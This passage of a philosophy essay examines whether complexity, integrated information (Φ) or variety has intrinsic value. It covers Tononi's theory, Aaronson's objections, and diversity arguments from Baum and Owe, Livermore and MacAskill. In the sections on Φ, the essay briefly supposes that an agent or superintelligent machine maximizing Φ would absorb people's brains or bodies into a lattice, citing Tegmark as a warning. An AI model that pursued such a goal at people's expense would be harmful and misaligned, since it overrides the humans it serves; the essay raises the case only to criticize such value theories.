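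The critics whom Kashdan quotes support this last point with the examples of starvation, war and the death of a loved one, all of which can be novel and can change how a person sees the world. They ask why a more intense horror wouldn't be even better if richness is good however it feels. This is the same problem as in the prisoner's case. A defender could answer that richness is good only in a life that goes well enough in other respects, but the theory would then need a minimum level of well-being that richness doesn't supply.

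The surveys can show that a minority of people, when made to choose, put richness above happiness and meaning. They were not designed to hold enjoyment fixed, and participants who chose the rich life may have expected to enjoy it more. The critics also object to inferring that everyone would benefit from richness because some people value it, an inference no survey can justify. The majorities who chose happiness don't disprove that conclusion, because something can be good even if most people don't choose it.

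A survey closer to the philosophical question would describe two lives with the same pleasure in every hour, one simple and one intricate, and ask which is better. Even if everyone chose the intricate one, Lee's warning would apply that preferring something might not mean thinking it good in itself. Lee observes that many people would prefer a world full of light to one in total darkness, but few would say that light is good in itself.

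## Measuring experience as integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has spent more than two decades developing the theory behind Φ. In the late 1990s he and Gerald Edelman argued that every experience is both a unified whole and one of a vast range of possible experiences. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they expected the brain activity behind experience to combine integration and variety in the same way, a combination they called dynamical complexity. In 2004 Tononi turned the idea into integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure.

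This theory would appeal to a defender of complexity. An experience gate adds a second condition that complexity doesn't guarantee. But if consciousness is a kind of complexity, maximizing that kind produces conscious worlds automatically, with no need to weigh structure against experience. The theory also seems to exclude the right worlds. Tononi and Boly (2025) argue in *Integrated Information Theory* that an ordinary computer, whatever program it runs, breaks up causally into many small modules with trivial integrated information scores. A planet covered in mining hardware would therefore be worth almost nothing. They also call consciousness the only "existence worth being", which sounds like a claim about value.

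### Calculating Φ

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out the current version of the theory in full. They start from five properties that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for itself, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. They then look for physical systems whose causes and effects have the same five properties.

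Suppose two switches, A and B, update together once a second. A always copies B's last state. B copies A's last state three times out of four and otherwise takes the opposite state. Both are on now.

First we ask how strongly the present state points to a particular next state. The probability that both switches will be on again is 3/4. If we had started from a random state, it would have been 1/4. The pair's information about its own future is the first probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

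3/4 × log₂(3/4 ÷ 1/4) ≈ 1.19

The factor in front, here 3/4, lowers the score of systems whose effects spread over many possible states. A similar calculation for the past also gives 1.19, since the most likely cause of both switches being on is that both were on a second ago. When the two figures differ, the theory uses the smaller one.

Next we cut the system by replacing a connection's signal with random noise, which can be done in one direction only. We then calculate how much less strongly the pair determines the same next state.

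| Connection cut | Probability that both stay on | Information lost | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| B to A | 3/8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1.19 | 0.59 |

Integrated information is measured at the cut that does the least damage, relative to the most damage a cut of its size could do, on the idea that a system is no more unified than it is across its weakest division. In this pair, that is the cut to the unreliable connection from A to B, so the pair's integrated information is 0.44. If A had no effect on B, this cut would have done no damage and the pair would have scored zero. Any circuit in which signals travel only one way scores zero for the same reason.

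The theory then compares overlapping candidates and counts only the one with the highest score as conscious. Neither of our switches affects itself, so each scores zero alone and the pair counts as conscious. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, two units out of three score 0.17 together, while all three score 0.13 and one of the pair alone scores 0.06. The pair is therefore the conscious system, and the third unit is part of its surroundings.

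So far the calculation has only identified which system is conscious. To find how much consciousness it has, we check what every subset of its units causes, and what causes it, within the system. Each subset whose causes and effects pass the cutting test is a distinction, and overlaps between the causes or effects of distinctions are relations. Φ is the sum of the scores of all the distinctions and relations. Their pattern is supposed to determine what the experience is like.

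The number of terms in this sum grows very quickly with the size of the system. A system of *n* two-state units has at most 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations. For two units, the limits are 3 distinctions and 7 relations. For five, they are 31 and about 2.1 billion, and for ten, they are 1,023 and a number with 308 digits.

### A universe arranged for the most Φ

In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023) studied how large total integrated information can get and which systems come close to the limit. Systems with reliable units come closer than those with noisy ones. Regular wiring also helps, because the sum over relations is largest when distinctions that reach equally far have equal scores. A uniform grid can potentially meet this condition, but a network with random connections can't.

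An agent that wanted as much Φ as possible would therefore have good reason to build a single enormous lattice rather than separate minds. Two systems of five units can have at most about 4.3 billion relations in total, while the limit for one system of ten is a 308-digit number. Since overlapping systems can't both be conscious, people whose brains became part of the lattice would stop being conscious as individuals. The agent would still increase Φ by absorbing everyone, as long as the lattice had no weakly connected parts.

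Barrett and colleagues note that a grid of logic gates can have arbitrarily high Φ while every gate is inactive, if the grid is large enough. According to integrated information theory, the grid would experience empty space, with no sense of time passing. The same grid scores badly on the measures that complexity theories started with. A short program can describe it by repeatedly adding a gate and connecting it to its neighbours, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. The program would also print the grid quickly for its size, so the grid has little logical depth. I would call this a degenerate optimum, at least for anyone who hoped the theory would promote things like symphonies and forests.

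Tononi and Boly would dispute that the experience is poor. They hold that even an experience of pure darkness and silence is immensely rich, because it takes a huge number of distinctions and relations to make it feel the way it does. They may be right about how experience works, but then looking at a blank wall is about as rich, in their sense, as watching an opera. People who prefer an intricate life usually have a different kind of richness in mind.

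### Aaronson's circuits and Tononi's grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, raised the problem of simple systems with huge scores in 2014. He used an earlier definition of Φ. Divide the system into two parts, A and B, and let EI(A→B) be how much B's output varies when A's input is random and B's is fixed. Then

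Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

and Φ is this sum for the division that makes it smallest relative to the size of the smaller part.

Aaronson's system takes *n* numbers, each between 0 and *p* − 1 for some large prime *p*, and multiplies them by a fixed matrix. In its basic form, all it does is turn the coefficients of a polynomial into the polynomial's values at *n* points. CD and DVD players rely on the same mathematics to correct errors, because it makes every group of outputs depend as much as possible on every group of inputs. That is also what Φ rewards. After a small change to avoid ties between divisions, he calculated

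Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

which is half of all the information in the system. With *n* around 10¹⁴, which he thought existing computers could manage, the score would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain.

One could object that no gate in a real machine connects directly to billions of others. Aaronson answered that sparser error-correcting codes achieve much the same effect with only a few connections per gate. He was confident that Φ could be made large for such a circuit, but he didn't calculate it.

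Tononi could have disputed the details, but he accepted the conclusion. Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, reports his reply that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, would be conscious if it were big enough. By Aaronson's reckoning, the score of such a grid grows roughly as √n, so a grid with four times as many gates scores twice as high. Gates strung along a line have a tiny score however many there are. (In version 4.0, which sums over all the relations, the totals for large grids can grow far faster than this.)

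Tononi tried to make the conscious grid less strange by asking Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. He argued that even this experience includes many locations, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Something physical has to specify these relations, he said, and a grid has causal relations of the right form. Aaronson replied that a rope also looks structured, with points to the left, to the right and in between, yet the theory assigns almost no consciousness to a line of gates. He added that a person's experience of a wall is no evidence that the wall is conscious.

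Their deeper disagreement was about what could count as evidence. Tononi compared the appeal to common sense with the old conviction that the Sun goes round the Earth. Aaronson thought the theory was more like a new thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice, and we would throw such a thermometer away. *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (Aaronson 2019) observes that we have no independent consciousness meter to calibrate a theory against, so clear cases are nearly all we have. Aaronson also pointed out that Tononi had relied on a clear case himself. Removing the cerebellum hardly affects a patient's consciousness, so Tononi counted it in the theory's favour that the cerebellum, with about 69 billion neurons, is badly suited to integration. But the cerebellum might have its own separate consciousness. If we can dismiss that as implausible, it is hard to see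 why we can't also dismiss the claim that the grid is conscious.

I think Aaronson has the stronger argument, but a complexity axiology has a problem even if Tononi is right. Pautz (2015) points out in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that a grid with ten times your brain's Φ would have ten times your "amount" of consciousness. Anyone who values worlds by their total Φ would then have to save the grid instead of nine people like you, which even someone who believes the grid is conscious can find absurd.

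Barrett and colleagues defend the theory by denying that high Φ means more consciousness in every sense. They suggest tracking at least three quantities: average Φ over time, how much the contents of experience vary, and how complex the causal structure is. An inactive grid has a high average Φ but no variation and minimal complexity, so they conclude that its consciousness is minimal. This is a sensible way to think about consciousness, but it removes the theory's appeal for a complexity theorist, which was that Φ seemed to make an outside standard unnecessary. Complexity and Φ are now separate quantities, and an outside standard is needed to decide how much each is worth.

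### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that the theory can't be tested. Mathematicians have proved that a network without feedback can reproduce the input-output behaviour of a network with feedback. Roughly, you unfold each loop into a chain of layers, one for each moment. The unfolded network behaves the same way, but its integrated information is zero because it has no loops.

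An unfolded copy of someone's brain would press the same buttons as the person in every experiment and describe the same pains and colours, but according to the theory only the person is conscious. Experimenters learn about other people's experiences from what those people say and do, so no experiment of this kind could show that the theory is right about the difference. If we instead take the copy's reports as seriously as the person's, the theory is false. Doerig and colleagues concluded that any theory that ties consciousness to causal structure faces this dilemma.

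Tononi and Boly reply that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. It works only if we define consciousness by what a system does, whereas they define it as the experience each of us knows from introspection. They point out that supporters of the theory had already used the same mathematical result to argue that two systems can behave alike without having the same experiences.

This seems to me a good answer to the objection that the theory is false, since behaving alike doesn't entail feeling alike, but a weaker answer to the objection that nobody can test it. I can introspect only on my own experience, and the copy would also claim to introspect. At best, the theory's supporters can test it on humans and extrapolate, and their conclusion about the unfolded copy depends entirely on that extrapolation. If two civilizations had the same books, arguments and machines, but one was run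 by unfolded brains, measuring value by total Φ would place nearly all of it in the other. Someone who cares only about experience could accept that, but it means Φ doesn't measure the complexity of anything a civilization makes or does.

### What the tests have shown

The strongest evidence for a link between consciousness and complexity comes from a method that Tononi's theory inspired. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and uniform. Doctors use an index of this variation to look for consciousness in brain-injured patients who can't respond. Barrett and colleagues think this supports the general idea that conscious brains combine information and integration, but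 the evidence fits weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably some rival theories.

A more direct test appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The Cogitate Consortium had supporters of integrated information theory and its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory, agree in advance on an experiment and each theory's predictions. Workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex central to this process. The consortium showed 256 people images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with three methods, including electrodes inside the skull. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would hold the content, and stay synchronized with each other, for as long as the image was visible. Workspace theory predicted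 a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

Neither theory did very well. Activity at the back of the brain tracked how long the image lasted, as Tononi's theory predicted, but the sustained synchronization among those areas didn't appear. The burst at the end that the workspace theory predicted was mostly missing, and the prefrontal cortex carried only some of the details that people could see. The missing synchronization is a serious problem for Tononi's theory, which ties experience to connections among those areas, although measuring synchronization isn't the same as measuring Φ.

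Nobody has measured Φ in any real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that at present nobody could. The formulas require the probability of a system's next state given its present state alone. At the levels of detail scientists normally use to model brains, the next state also depends on earlier states, so Φ is undefined. Researchers have calculated Φ only for toy networks like our two switches. For brains they use proxies, which Barrett and colleagues say are not even approximations, since an approximation needs a well-defined quantity to approximate. Different proxies often move in opposite directions when a model changes. Barrett and colleagues don't know whether the formulas can be repaired, and until they are, "maximize Φ" can't be used to rank real worlds.

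### Amount without valence

Even if someone repairs them, Φ would still be a sum of scores that are never below zero, and it would not show whether an experience is good or bad for whoever has it. A prisoner's torment would have a higher Φ than an afternoon in the garden if it involved more relations. Albantakis and colleagues explicitly exclude mood and emotion from their list of essential properties because an experience without them is conceivable. The theory might one day identify the particular structure that pain consists of, and Tononi and Boly hope that it could help settle whether bees feel pain. But that would mean looking at the structure's pattern instead of its total Φ. Barrett and colleagues doubt that the theory can capture the capacity for suffering at all.

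A perfect measure of consciousness would also leave open whether consciousness is good. The neutral view Lee favours gives no reason to want more Φ as such. People who think experience is valuable in itself would learn from the theory only where experience occurs.

The physicist Max Tegmark faced a related difficulty in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), where he considered which final goals, defined in purely physical terms, we could give a superintelligent machine, including complexity and integrated information. He warned that the future is unlikely to contain humans unless we work out rigorously how the particles of the universe ought to be arranged. Φ is a poor candidate by that standard because its formulas don't yet apply to real systems, and if they did, a machine maximizing Φ might do best by using the matter in our bodies to build a lattice.

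Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about suffering in animals and machines, objects more generally to basing moral value on abstract informational quantities. One reason to agree with him is that we calculated the two switches' score without asking whether anything could go well or badly for them. We wouldn't have to ask this about a trillion switches either, though the calculation would be much longer.

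## Valuing variety for its own sake

A universe filled with copies of one blissful dreamer passes every version of the experience gate, and counting valence only raises its score. The repetition seems to be the problem. Measuring the logical depth of the world as a whole can discount the copies, but it also gives high scores to ledgers nobody reads. A more direct repair is to treat variety as good in itself, so that two kinds of thing are better than one, other things being equal.

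Philosophers who value variety for its own sake disagree about what should vary. Some value variety in anything, while others value it only among good things or only among experiences. The difference matters because, on the first view, a hospital whose patients have forty different diseases is in one way better than a hospital whose patients all have the same one.

### Angels, stones and a thousand Virgils

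Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, trace the idea that variety is valuable in itself at least to Thomas Aquinas. He wrote that an angel is better than a stone, but that it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. This conflicts with adding up values. If an angel is worth 10 and a stone 1, two angels are worth 20 and the mixed pair 11. For the mixed pair to be at least as good, either it must get a bonus of 9 or more for being mixed, or a second angel must add no more value than the stone does. Later theories use both devices.

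Aquinas holds that every creature is good insofar as it exists. Even the stone is therefore a small good, so the comparison does not involve weighing variety against anything bad.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave variety a much larger role. In *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, he compared the world to a building plot of fixed size. Just as a sensible builder fits in as many rooms as the plot allows, the world should contain as many kinds of thing as its extent in space and time allows. He later used a similar idea against the philosopher Pierre Bayle, who had argued that a God with the greatest love of virtue would have kept vice out of the world. Leibniz answered that virtue is the noblest quality of creatures but not their only good one, and that wisdom requires variety. Owning a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, or eating nothing but partridge, would be a kind of poverty. He concluded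 that nature needed animals, plants and lifeless bodies as well as rational minds, even though vice came with them.

Everything on Leibniz's list is worth having at least once. Part of his argument is instrumental, since he asked what an intelligent creature would think about if it had nothing unintelligent to study.

Franz Brentano, and later Roderick Chisholm, explicitly limited the value of variety to good things. On their principle, a whole that combines two different goods is better than one that combines two similar goods, if each good is equally valuable on its own. An hour of music and an hour with a painting would be better than two equally good hours with paintings. The principle gives no reason to prefer two different kinds of headache to two of the same kind.

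Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, instead let repetition count for less. He set out principles on which extra people add more value when the population is small than when it is large. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, explains that Hurka drew on the way people treat endangered animals. We go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because they are few, and perhaps something similar holds for people.

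Sider offers his own formula of this type. For people whose lives are good, rank them from best off to worst off, let u₁ to uₙ be how well their lives go, and choose a number *r* slightly above 1. Then

value = u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + … + uₙ/rⁿ⁻¹

With *r* = 1.01 and every life at 100, the total can never exceed 10,100, the value of 101 people counted in full. A trillion copies of one happy person would therefore be worth hardly more than a thousand copies. But a trillion happy people who were all different would be worth the same as the trillion copies, because the formula doesn't depend on whether people are alike. Diminishing value favors variety only if we count separately within each kind, as conservationists do with species.

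Sider offered the formula, without endorsing it, to answer James Hudson. Hudson had objected that, on theories like Hurka's, whether it is right to create a happy hermit could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Sider's formula avoids that result because an extra good life always raises the total, but the Egyptians still affect how much the hermit adds. Any theory that values variety has the same feature, since a life's novelty depends on which other lives exist. The philosopher William MacAskill accepts this in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He writes that if history already contained trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, it would be natural to think that creating something new was more valuable than creating another replica.

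### What to put in the space capsule

Baum and Owe ask whether variety is valuable in general, not only among things that are already good. One might object that variety can't be intrinsically valuable because it is a relation between things. Napoleon's hat, for example, is precious because of its relation to Napoleon, so its value isn't intrinsic to the hat. They answer that a frog and a human together make up a "group object", and that the diversity of the pair belongs to the pair as height belongs to a person.

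Their first thought experiment adapts Moore's test of asking whether a thing would be good if it existed alone. In it, the universe is about to turn to dust, and humanity can send one indestructible capsule into the emptiness. The capsule can carry three cups, three balls, three shoes, or one of each. Baum and Owe would send one of each, although nobody will ever see or use them. They think the second cup would add less value than the first, and the third less than the second.

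They notice that these would be the last relics of civilization, so our interest in them may resemble our interest in Napoleon's hat. To remove that connection, they replace the household objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit. These can exist only inside the capsule, and we know only that the three differ. They still want one of each, even if a random process chooses and humans can only hope for a result. From this they confidently conclude that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases.

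Using invented objects removes one explanation of the preference but makes another more likely, which is that people who know nothing about the three objects want to spread the risk. If each kind has an even chance of being worthwhile, and the chances are independent, then three blarghs leave a one-in-two chance that everything in the capsule is worthless, while one of each kind leaves only a one-in-eight chance. The expected number of worthwhile objects is the same either way, but people often want to avoid ending up with nothing. A cleaner test would stipulate that blarghs, criftulas and dombits are all worthless on their own. It is then much harder to care whether the capsule holds three kinds or one.

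Baum and Owe reach firmer conclusions when the capsule holds living things. If three people will spend the rest of their lives in it, and their lives would go equally well whoever the others are, Baum and Owe prefer a more diverse group. They apply this preference even to violent bank robbers. The legal scholar Patrick Shin had argued that it would be absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of robbers or of their hostages, and that racial diversity therefore has value only in certain settings, such as education. Baum and Owe reply that if the only survivors of the universe have to be robbers, a racially diverse group is still better.

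### The maximization box

Their second thought experiment concerns large amounts of diversity. A box makes whatever you put in it as diverse as possible, changes nothing else and takes no effort to use. They ask whether you should put in things like the Amazon rainforest, the human population or the Milky Way.

The philosopher Katie McShane gives a reason to doubt that more diversity is always better. She imagines a world with so many and such different kinds of things that nature has hardly any unity or cohesion. Baum and Owe see the appeal of the "happy medium" view, on which a middle amount of diversity is best, but they favour the view that more is better. They suspect that people dislike extreme diversity because it damages real ecosystems and societies, damage that the box rules out by stipulation. They also suspect that the preference for a middle amount is partly aesthetic, like the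 preference for paintings that are neither plain nor messy, and they think people can't picture such complex systems well enough to judge them.

If we can't picture extreme diversity, our favourable reactions to it are no more reliable than our unfavourable ones. The argument then has to rely on the general assumption that more of a good thing is better, which is what McShane questions. She could reply that unity is good in itself and not just useful to an ecosystem. Baum and Owe admit that their intuitions don't settle the matter.

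It is also unclear what the box would do. Suppose everyone comes out speaking one shared language and one other. The box could give each person a second language unrelated to any other, create a rich family of related languages, or make some languages common and others rare. Each result would be the most diverse under some definition. Baum and Owe tentatively prefer a definition that counts variety in the overall pattern as well as in its elements.

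### How much wellbeing to give up for variety

Baum and Owe weigh diversity against other goods in their third thought experiment. A genie will rearrange all the matter in the cosmos into whatever configuration is morally best, without misunderstanding our request. If wellbeing is the only good, the best configuration may be a single pattern of atoms repeated everywhere, which they call tiling the universe. A more varied cosmos would probably contain less wellbeing.

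Baum and Owe agree that diversity should not be a factor of high importance when other intrinsic values are at stake, but they disagree about whether it should count at all in those cases. One of them gives strict priority to wellbeing, or whatever the other intrinsic goods are, and would use diversity only to break ties. The other would give diversity a small weight, and so would give up a little of the other goods to get more of it. Neither has an argument that the other ought to accept.

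An invented example shows how little either policy might change. Suppose the genie can fill a million planets, and the best design yields 100 units of wellbeing per planet. A thousand other designs yield 99 each. The tie-breaker makes no difference because there is no tie, so the genie builds a million identical planets. Now suppose that each additional design the genie uses adds 5 units of value. The genie builds one planet of each of the thousand other kinds, losing 1,000 units of wellbeing and gaining 5,000 for variety. The remaining 999,000 planets are still identical. Raising the bonus to 500 units wouldn't help, because the rule rewards only the first planet of each kind. To favor a world that is varied throughout, the theory must also reward spreading planets evenly across designs, or count each further copy of a design for less.

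The philosopher Elliott Sober raised a related worry about biodiversity. In a world with many species, losing a few reduces diversity only slightly, yet some environmentalists care intensely about every extinction. Neil Levy made the same point about cultures. He imagined a machine that painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the dominant culture. They may be better off afterwards, but the disappearance of their culture still seems bad, and in a world with many cultures the small drop in diversity can't explain why. Baum and Owe reply that these cases show only that diversity isn't the sole thing people value, which is a fair answer because they never claimed it was. But if a complexity theorist adds variety to the theory to protect forests or minority cultures, the protection is weaker the more varied the world already is.

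### From varied things to varied experience

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) defends variety by asking what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He expects us to prefer life to sterile rock, and reefs and rainforests to microbes alone. He also expects us to hope for creatures who tell jokes, wonder about the stars, and disagree about art and ethics. He acknowledges that he has stated this view vividly but has not argued for it.

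Most of Schwitzgebel's comparisons change more than variety. Moving from rock to microbes adds life, and moving from forests to philosophers adds thought. Only the final comparison, between creatures who share the same opinions and creatures who don't, comes close to isolating variety, and there he hopes that the quarrels won't be genocidal. According to readers of his reply, the philosopher Walter Veit objects more broadly that a widely shared preference doesn't show that anything is good independently of whoever values it. George Sher similarly dismissed the intrinsic value of social diversity as a matter of taste. Baum and Owe answer that this objection would rule out every claim about intrinsic value, including claims about happiness, so it gives no special reason to doubt variety.

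The legal scholar Michael Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, thinks variety matters only among experiences. A sweet shop has diversity, as a rainforest does, so someone who values diversity of things has to explain why the sweets don't count. Livermore argues that they don't count because morality concerns beings with a point of view. He sees no moral difference between Moore's beautiful and ugly worlds, since both are uninhabited. His theory, *heteric welfarism*, ranks worlds by how much wellbeing they contain, how fairly people share it and how varied their experiences are.

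He supports it with a case called Copied Colonies. A society sends starships carrying frozen embryos, and robots raise the first generation on arrival. Each ship becomes a permanent colony of about a million people around its own star. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries the same set of embryos, split into identical twins. Under the Unique Plan, every ship has a different founding population. The Identical Plan is easier, so it produces many more colonies and more people with lives worth living, but the colonies remain very similar for as long as they last.

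Livermore then rules out the obvious practical reasons for preferring the Unique Plan. Different populations might insure against an unexpected disaster, so he stipulates that the Identical Plan still does better once we allow for risk. The colonists might find their projects less worthwhile if others were doing the same things elsewhere, so he stipulates that they don't mind. By construction, the Identical Plan contains more total wellbeing. If it still seems worse in some respect, Livermore thinks this is because so many of its lives are near repeats.

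He claims only that variety counts for something, so he can still prefer the Identical Plan overall if the gain in wellbeing is large enough. The case is useful because both plans contain humans of the same general sort, with friends, families and free will, whereas Schwitzgebel's planets differ from each other much more than these plans do.

Restricting the value to experience changes which losses matter. The extinction of a species is bad in this respect if a way of experiencing the world disappears with it, as presumably happened with the Neanderthals. Losing a plant matters only if it affects the experiences of other creatures. Creating new kinds of experience, including artificial ones, can also be good on this theory, since it gives no extra weight to existing species.

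Valuing variety for its own sake also bears on whether people should reduce the suffering of wild animals. Livermore imagines a programme that gives prey animals contraceptives and gives predators vegetarian food and toys to chase. The animals would suffer less, but they might become half domesticated and lose much of the variety in their lives. He counts this as a reason against the programme, even where it reduces suffering more cheaply than farm reforms.

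### Better for everyone, but worse

Welfare economists usually accept two principles named after Vilfredo Pareto. Pareto Indifference is the principle that two worlds are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Pareto Ordering is the principle that one world is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

Livermore has to reject Indifference for variety to count at all, and Ordering too if variety can do more than break ties. Imagine a society whose members live in many different ways, all at a wellbeing level of 80. A reform would raise everyone to 81 but leave them living nearly the same life. A heteric welfarist could oppose the reform even though it makes everyone better off. One of Baum and Owe uses diversity only as a tie-breaker and would support it.

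In a short proof published by Forethought, MacAskill shows that the conflict doesn't depend on the details of Livermore's theory. He compares two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, people lead very different and very good lives. In Homogeneity, everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. Raising everyone in Variety to that person's level, without making their lives any more alike, is an improvement by the Ordering principle. The resulting world has the same wellbeing levels as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good if only the number of people at each level matters. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety, and anyone who prefers Variety has to reject at least one step of the proof.

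MacAskill and Livermore both keep weaker versions of the principles, on which making someone better off and nobody worse off is still an improvement if variety stays the same. This is consistent, but a member of the varied society can still ask for whom the reform would be worse. Egalitarians face the same question when they regret an inequality that harms nobody, and Livermore acknowledges the similarity.

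Valuing variety can also conflict with equal treatment. Suppose a medicine can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform culture. Valuing variety gives us a reason to save the small group. Livermore suggests that equal respect might outweigh this reason when lives are at stake, but that variety might prevail in milder cases, such as deciding who receives a scarce fertility treatment. The theory doesn't specify at what point equal respect outweighs variety.

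Valuing variety for its own sake also doesn't guarantee good lives. Livermore compares a world of 100,000 people with extremely fulfilling and varied lives to a larger world of people whose lives are barely worth living but extraordinarily different from each other. His theory can rank the second world higher if it has enough people and enough variety. He thinks intuitions may differ about whether this is repugnant. He also suspects that people recoil from huge populations with barely good lives partly because they picture everyone in them as alike.

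### Pleasures that repeat

Livermore reports that Ben Bramble defends a stronger principle about a single life. According to Bramble, purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves to how well a person's life goes as a whole. A thousandth identical massage might still put someone in a better mood for other things, but its pleasure would add nothing further. Livermore makes a milder claim about populations, that near repeats give some reason to prefer a more varied world.

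Travis Timmerman and Felipe Pereira object that Bramble may be treating pleasure and pain differently without justification, if repeated pleasures don't affect the value of a life but repeated pains do. Suppose someone has the same pleasure worth 10 and the same pain worth −1 every day. Each day seems well worth having, but after a thousand days the pleasure has counted once and the pain a thousand times, for a total of −990. Treating pain like pleasure would be worse still, because a jailer who inflicted exactly the same torment every day would do no further harm to his prisoner's life after the first day.

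Livermore replies that pleasure and suffering are very different, and that treating them alike needs as much defence as treating them differently. That is true, but it doesn't make −990 a plausible score for a life of good days. A less extreme principle, on which repeated pleasures count for less but still count for something, would reduce the problem.

MacAskill argues from variety within a life to variety across lives. He thinks most of us, given an extremely long life, would prefer many wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the best one, even if we could never be bored. If we should judge a world by imagining that we live through every life in it, we have the same reason to want those lives to differ. The argument's weak point is that nobody actually lives through every life. A person who repeats one experience forever loses something by missing all the others, but when a million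 copies live the same life, each lives it only once, so none of them goes through the repetition.

### Sickness, poverty and hell

If variety is good among all things, it is good among bad ones too. Mathieu Bouville pointed out that a population in which most people are clever and healthy becomes more diverse if we add stupid and sick people. Sahotra Sarkar made the same point about adding poor people to a rich society.

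Baum and Owe reply that wealth is mainly useful for other things, so we should compare cases in which wealth makes no difference to happiness. If a rich family and a poor family are as happy as two rich families, the mixed pair isn't obviously worse, and it may even be good for people to find happiness in different ways. They also distinguish diversity of types from diversity of amounts. People who value diversity of species or cultures have types in mind, while Bouville and Sarkar describe differences in how much health or money people have. Baum and Owe add that, by some definitions, inequality reduces diversity because a group is more diverse when amounts are more even.

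The comparison of equally happy families removes what is bad about poverty, so it relies on a judgement about wellbeing. The distinction between types and amounts doesn't help much with illness, because diseases come in types, and a town with malaria, measles and cholera has more types than a town with measles alone. An appeal to evenness has a similar weakness, because a population split equally between "healthy" and "sick" is more even than one in which nearly everyone is well.

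The problem is clearest with suffering. Suppose a hundred people are in equally terrible pain, and either they all have the same kind of pain or each has a different kind. A theory can take one of three positions.

| Effect of variety among pains | Ranking | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the world better | Different pains are better | Inventive cruelty improves the world |
| Makes the world worse | The same pain is better | Further copies of a torment matter less and less |
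| None | Equally bad | Variety counts for joy but not for pain |

Livermore rejects the top row because, if rarity counted in favour of any experience, a world where someone suffers in a sufficiently distinctive way could be better than one where that person has a good but ordinary life. He therefore limits the value to diversity of wellbeing, so that positive experiences count for more if they differ from other positive experiences, while suffering is equally bad whether it is common or rare.

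Baum and Owe find a version of this case difficult. If the capsule must hold three people in excruciating pain, they tentatively prefer that all three have the same type of pain, since the existence of a type of pain may be bad in itself. They add that people have little practice thinking about the diversity of bad things. MacAskill leans the same way when he compares a hell where each person suffers a different torture with one where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in the first. He finds the varied hell worse even though the uniform one contains more total suffering, but this is less clear to him than his preference for variety among good lives.

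His position leads to what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem. If repeated suffering counts for less, a world that already contains enough of one torment hardly gets worse when we add more victims of it. One barely good life could then make up for a vast number of added victims. He regards his theory's treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it.

Livermore's position seems the best of the three, because a victim's pain is no milder if someone in another galaxy feels the same. But joy is no weaker if it duplicates someone else's, so we need a reason to discount duplicate joy and not duplicate pain. Livermore argues that we try to minimize suffering and maximize wellbeing, so we may care about variety in wellbeing and not in suffering. This allows for the asymmetry but doesn't quite explain it.

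### Whether variety depends on a prior list of goods

Valuing variety can prevent repetition without any account of what is good. Baum and Owe's preference for one blargh, one criftula and one dombit requires only that the three differ. But an agent that maximized variety in this sense would have no reason to prefer a thousand different poems to a thousand different pages of random letters, or to a thousand different illnesses. It would need a judgement about what is good or bad for people to exclude the illnesses, and a judgement about which differences are worth having to exclude the random pages. MacAskill acknowledges this in his Forethought draft, where considered moral judgements determine what counts as "variety worth having".

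The dependence is only partial, since two people can agree completely about how good each life is, yet disagree about whether to create a million copies of the best one. Valuing variety settles that question, which a list of goods leaves open. It could even be a reason to choose a life that everyone ranks second, because nobody has lived it yet.

This is a mixed result for a complexity axiology. If two worlds had the same total wellbeing, shared equally fairly, Livermore's theory would favour one with ten thousand simple joys, such as warm baths and the smell of rain, over one with a few hundred intricate joys, provided the simple joys were more varied. On this theory, replacing a simple joy with an intricate one improves the world only if the new experience is better for someone or less like the others. A defender of complexity could answer that a varied collection has a higher Kolmogorov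 complexity than a pile of copies, but the random pages would have a higher complexity still.

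## Deciding which differences count

A theory on which variety is valuable needs a way to judge how different things are. Baum and Owe think it is better to preserve a rodent species and a frog species than a rodent species and a marsupial species, because rodents and marsupials are both mammals. Both pairs contain two species, so counting species can't explain the preference.

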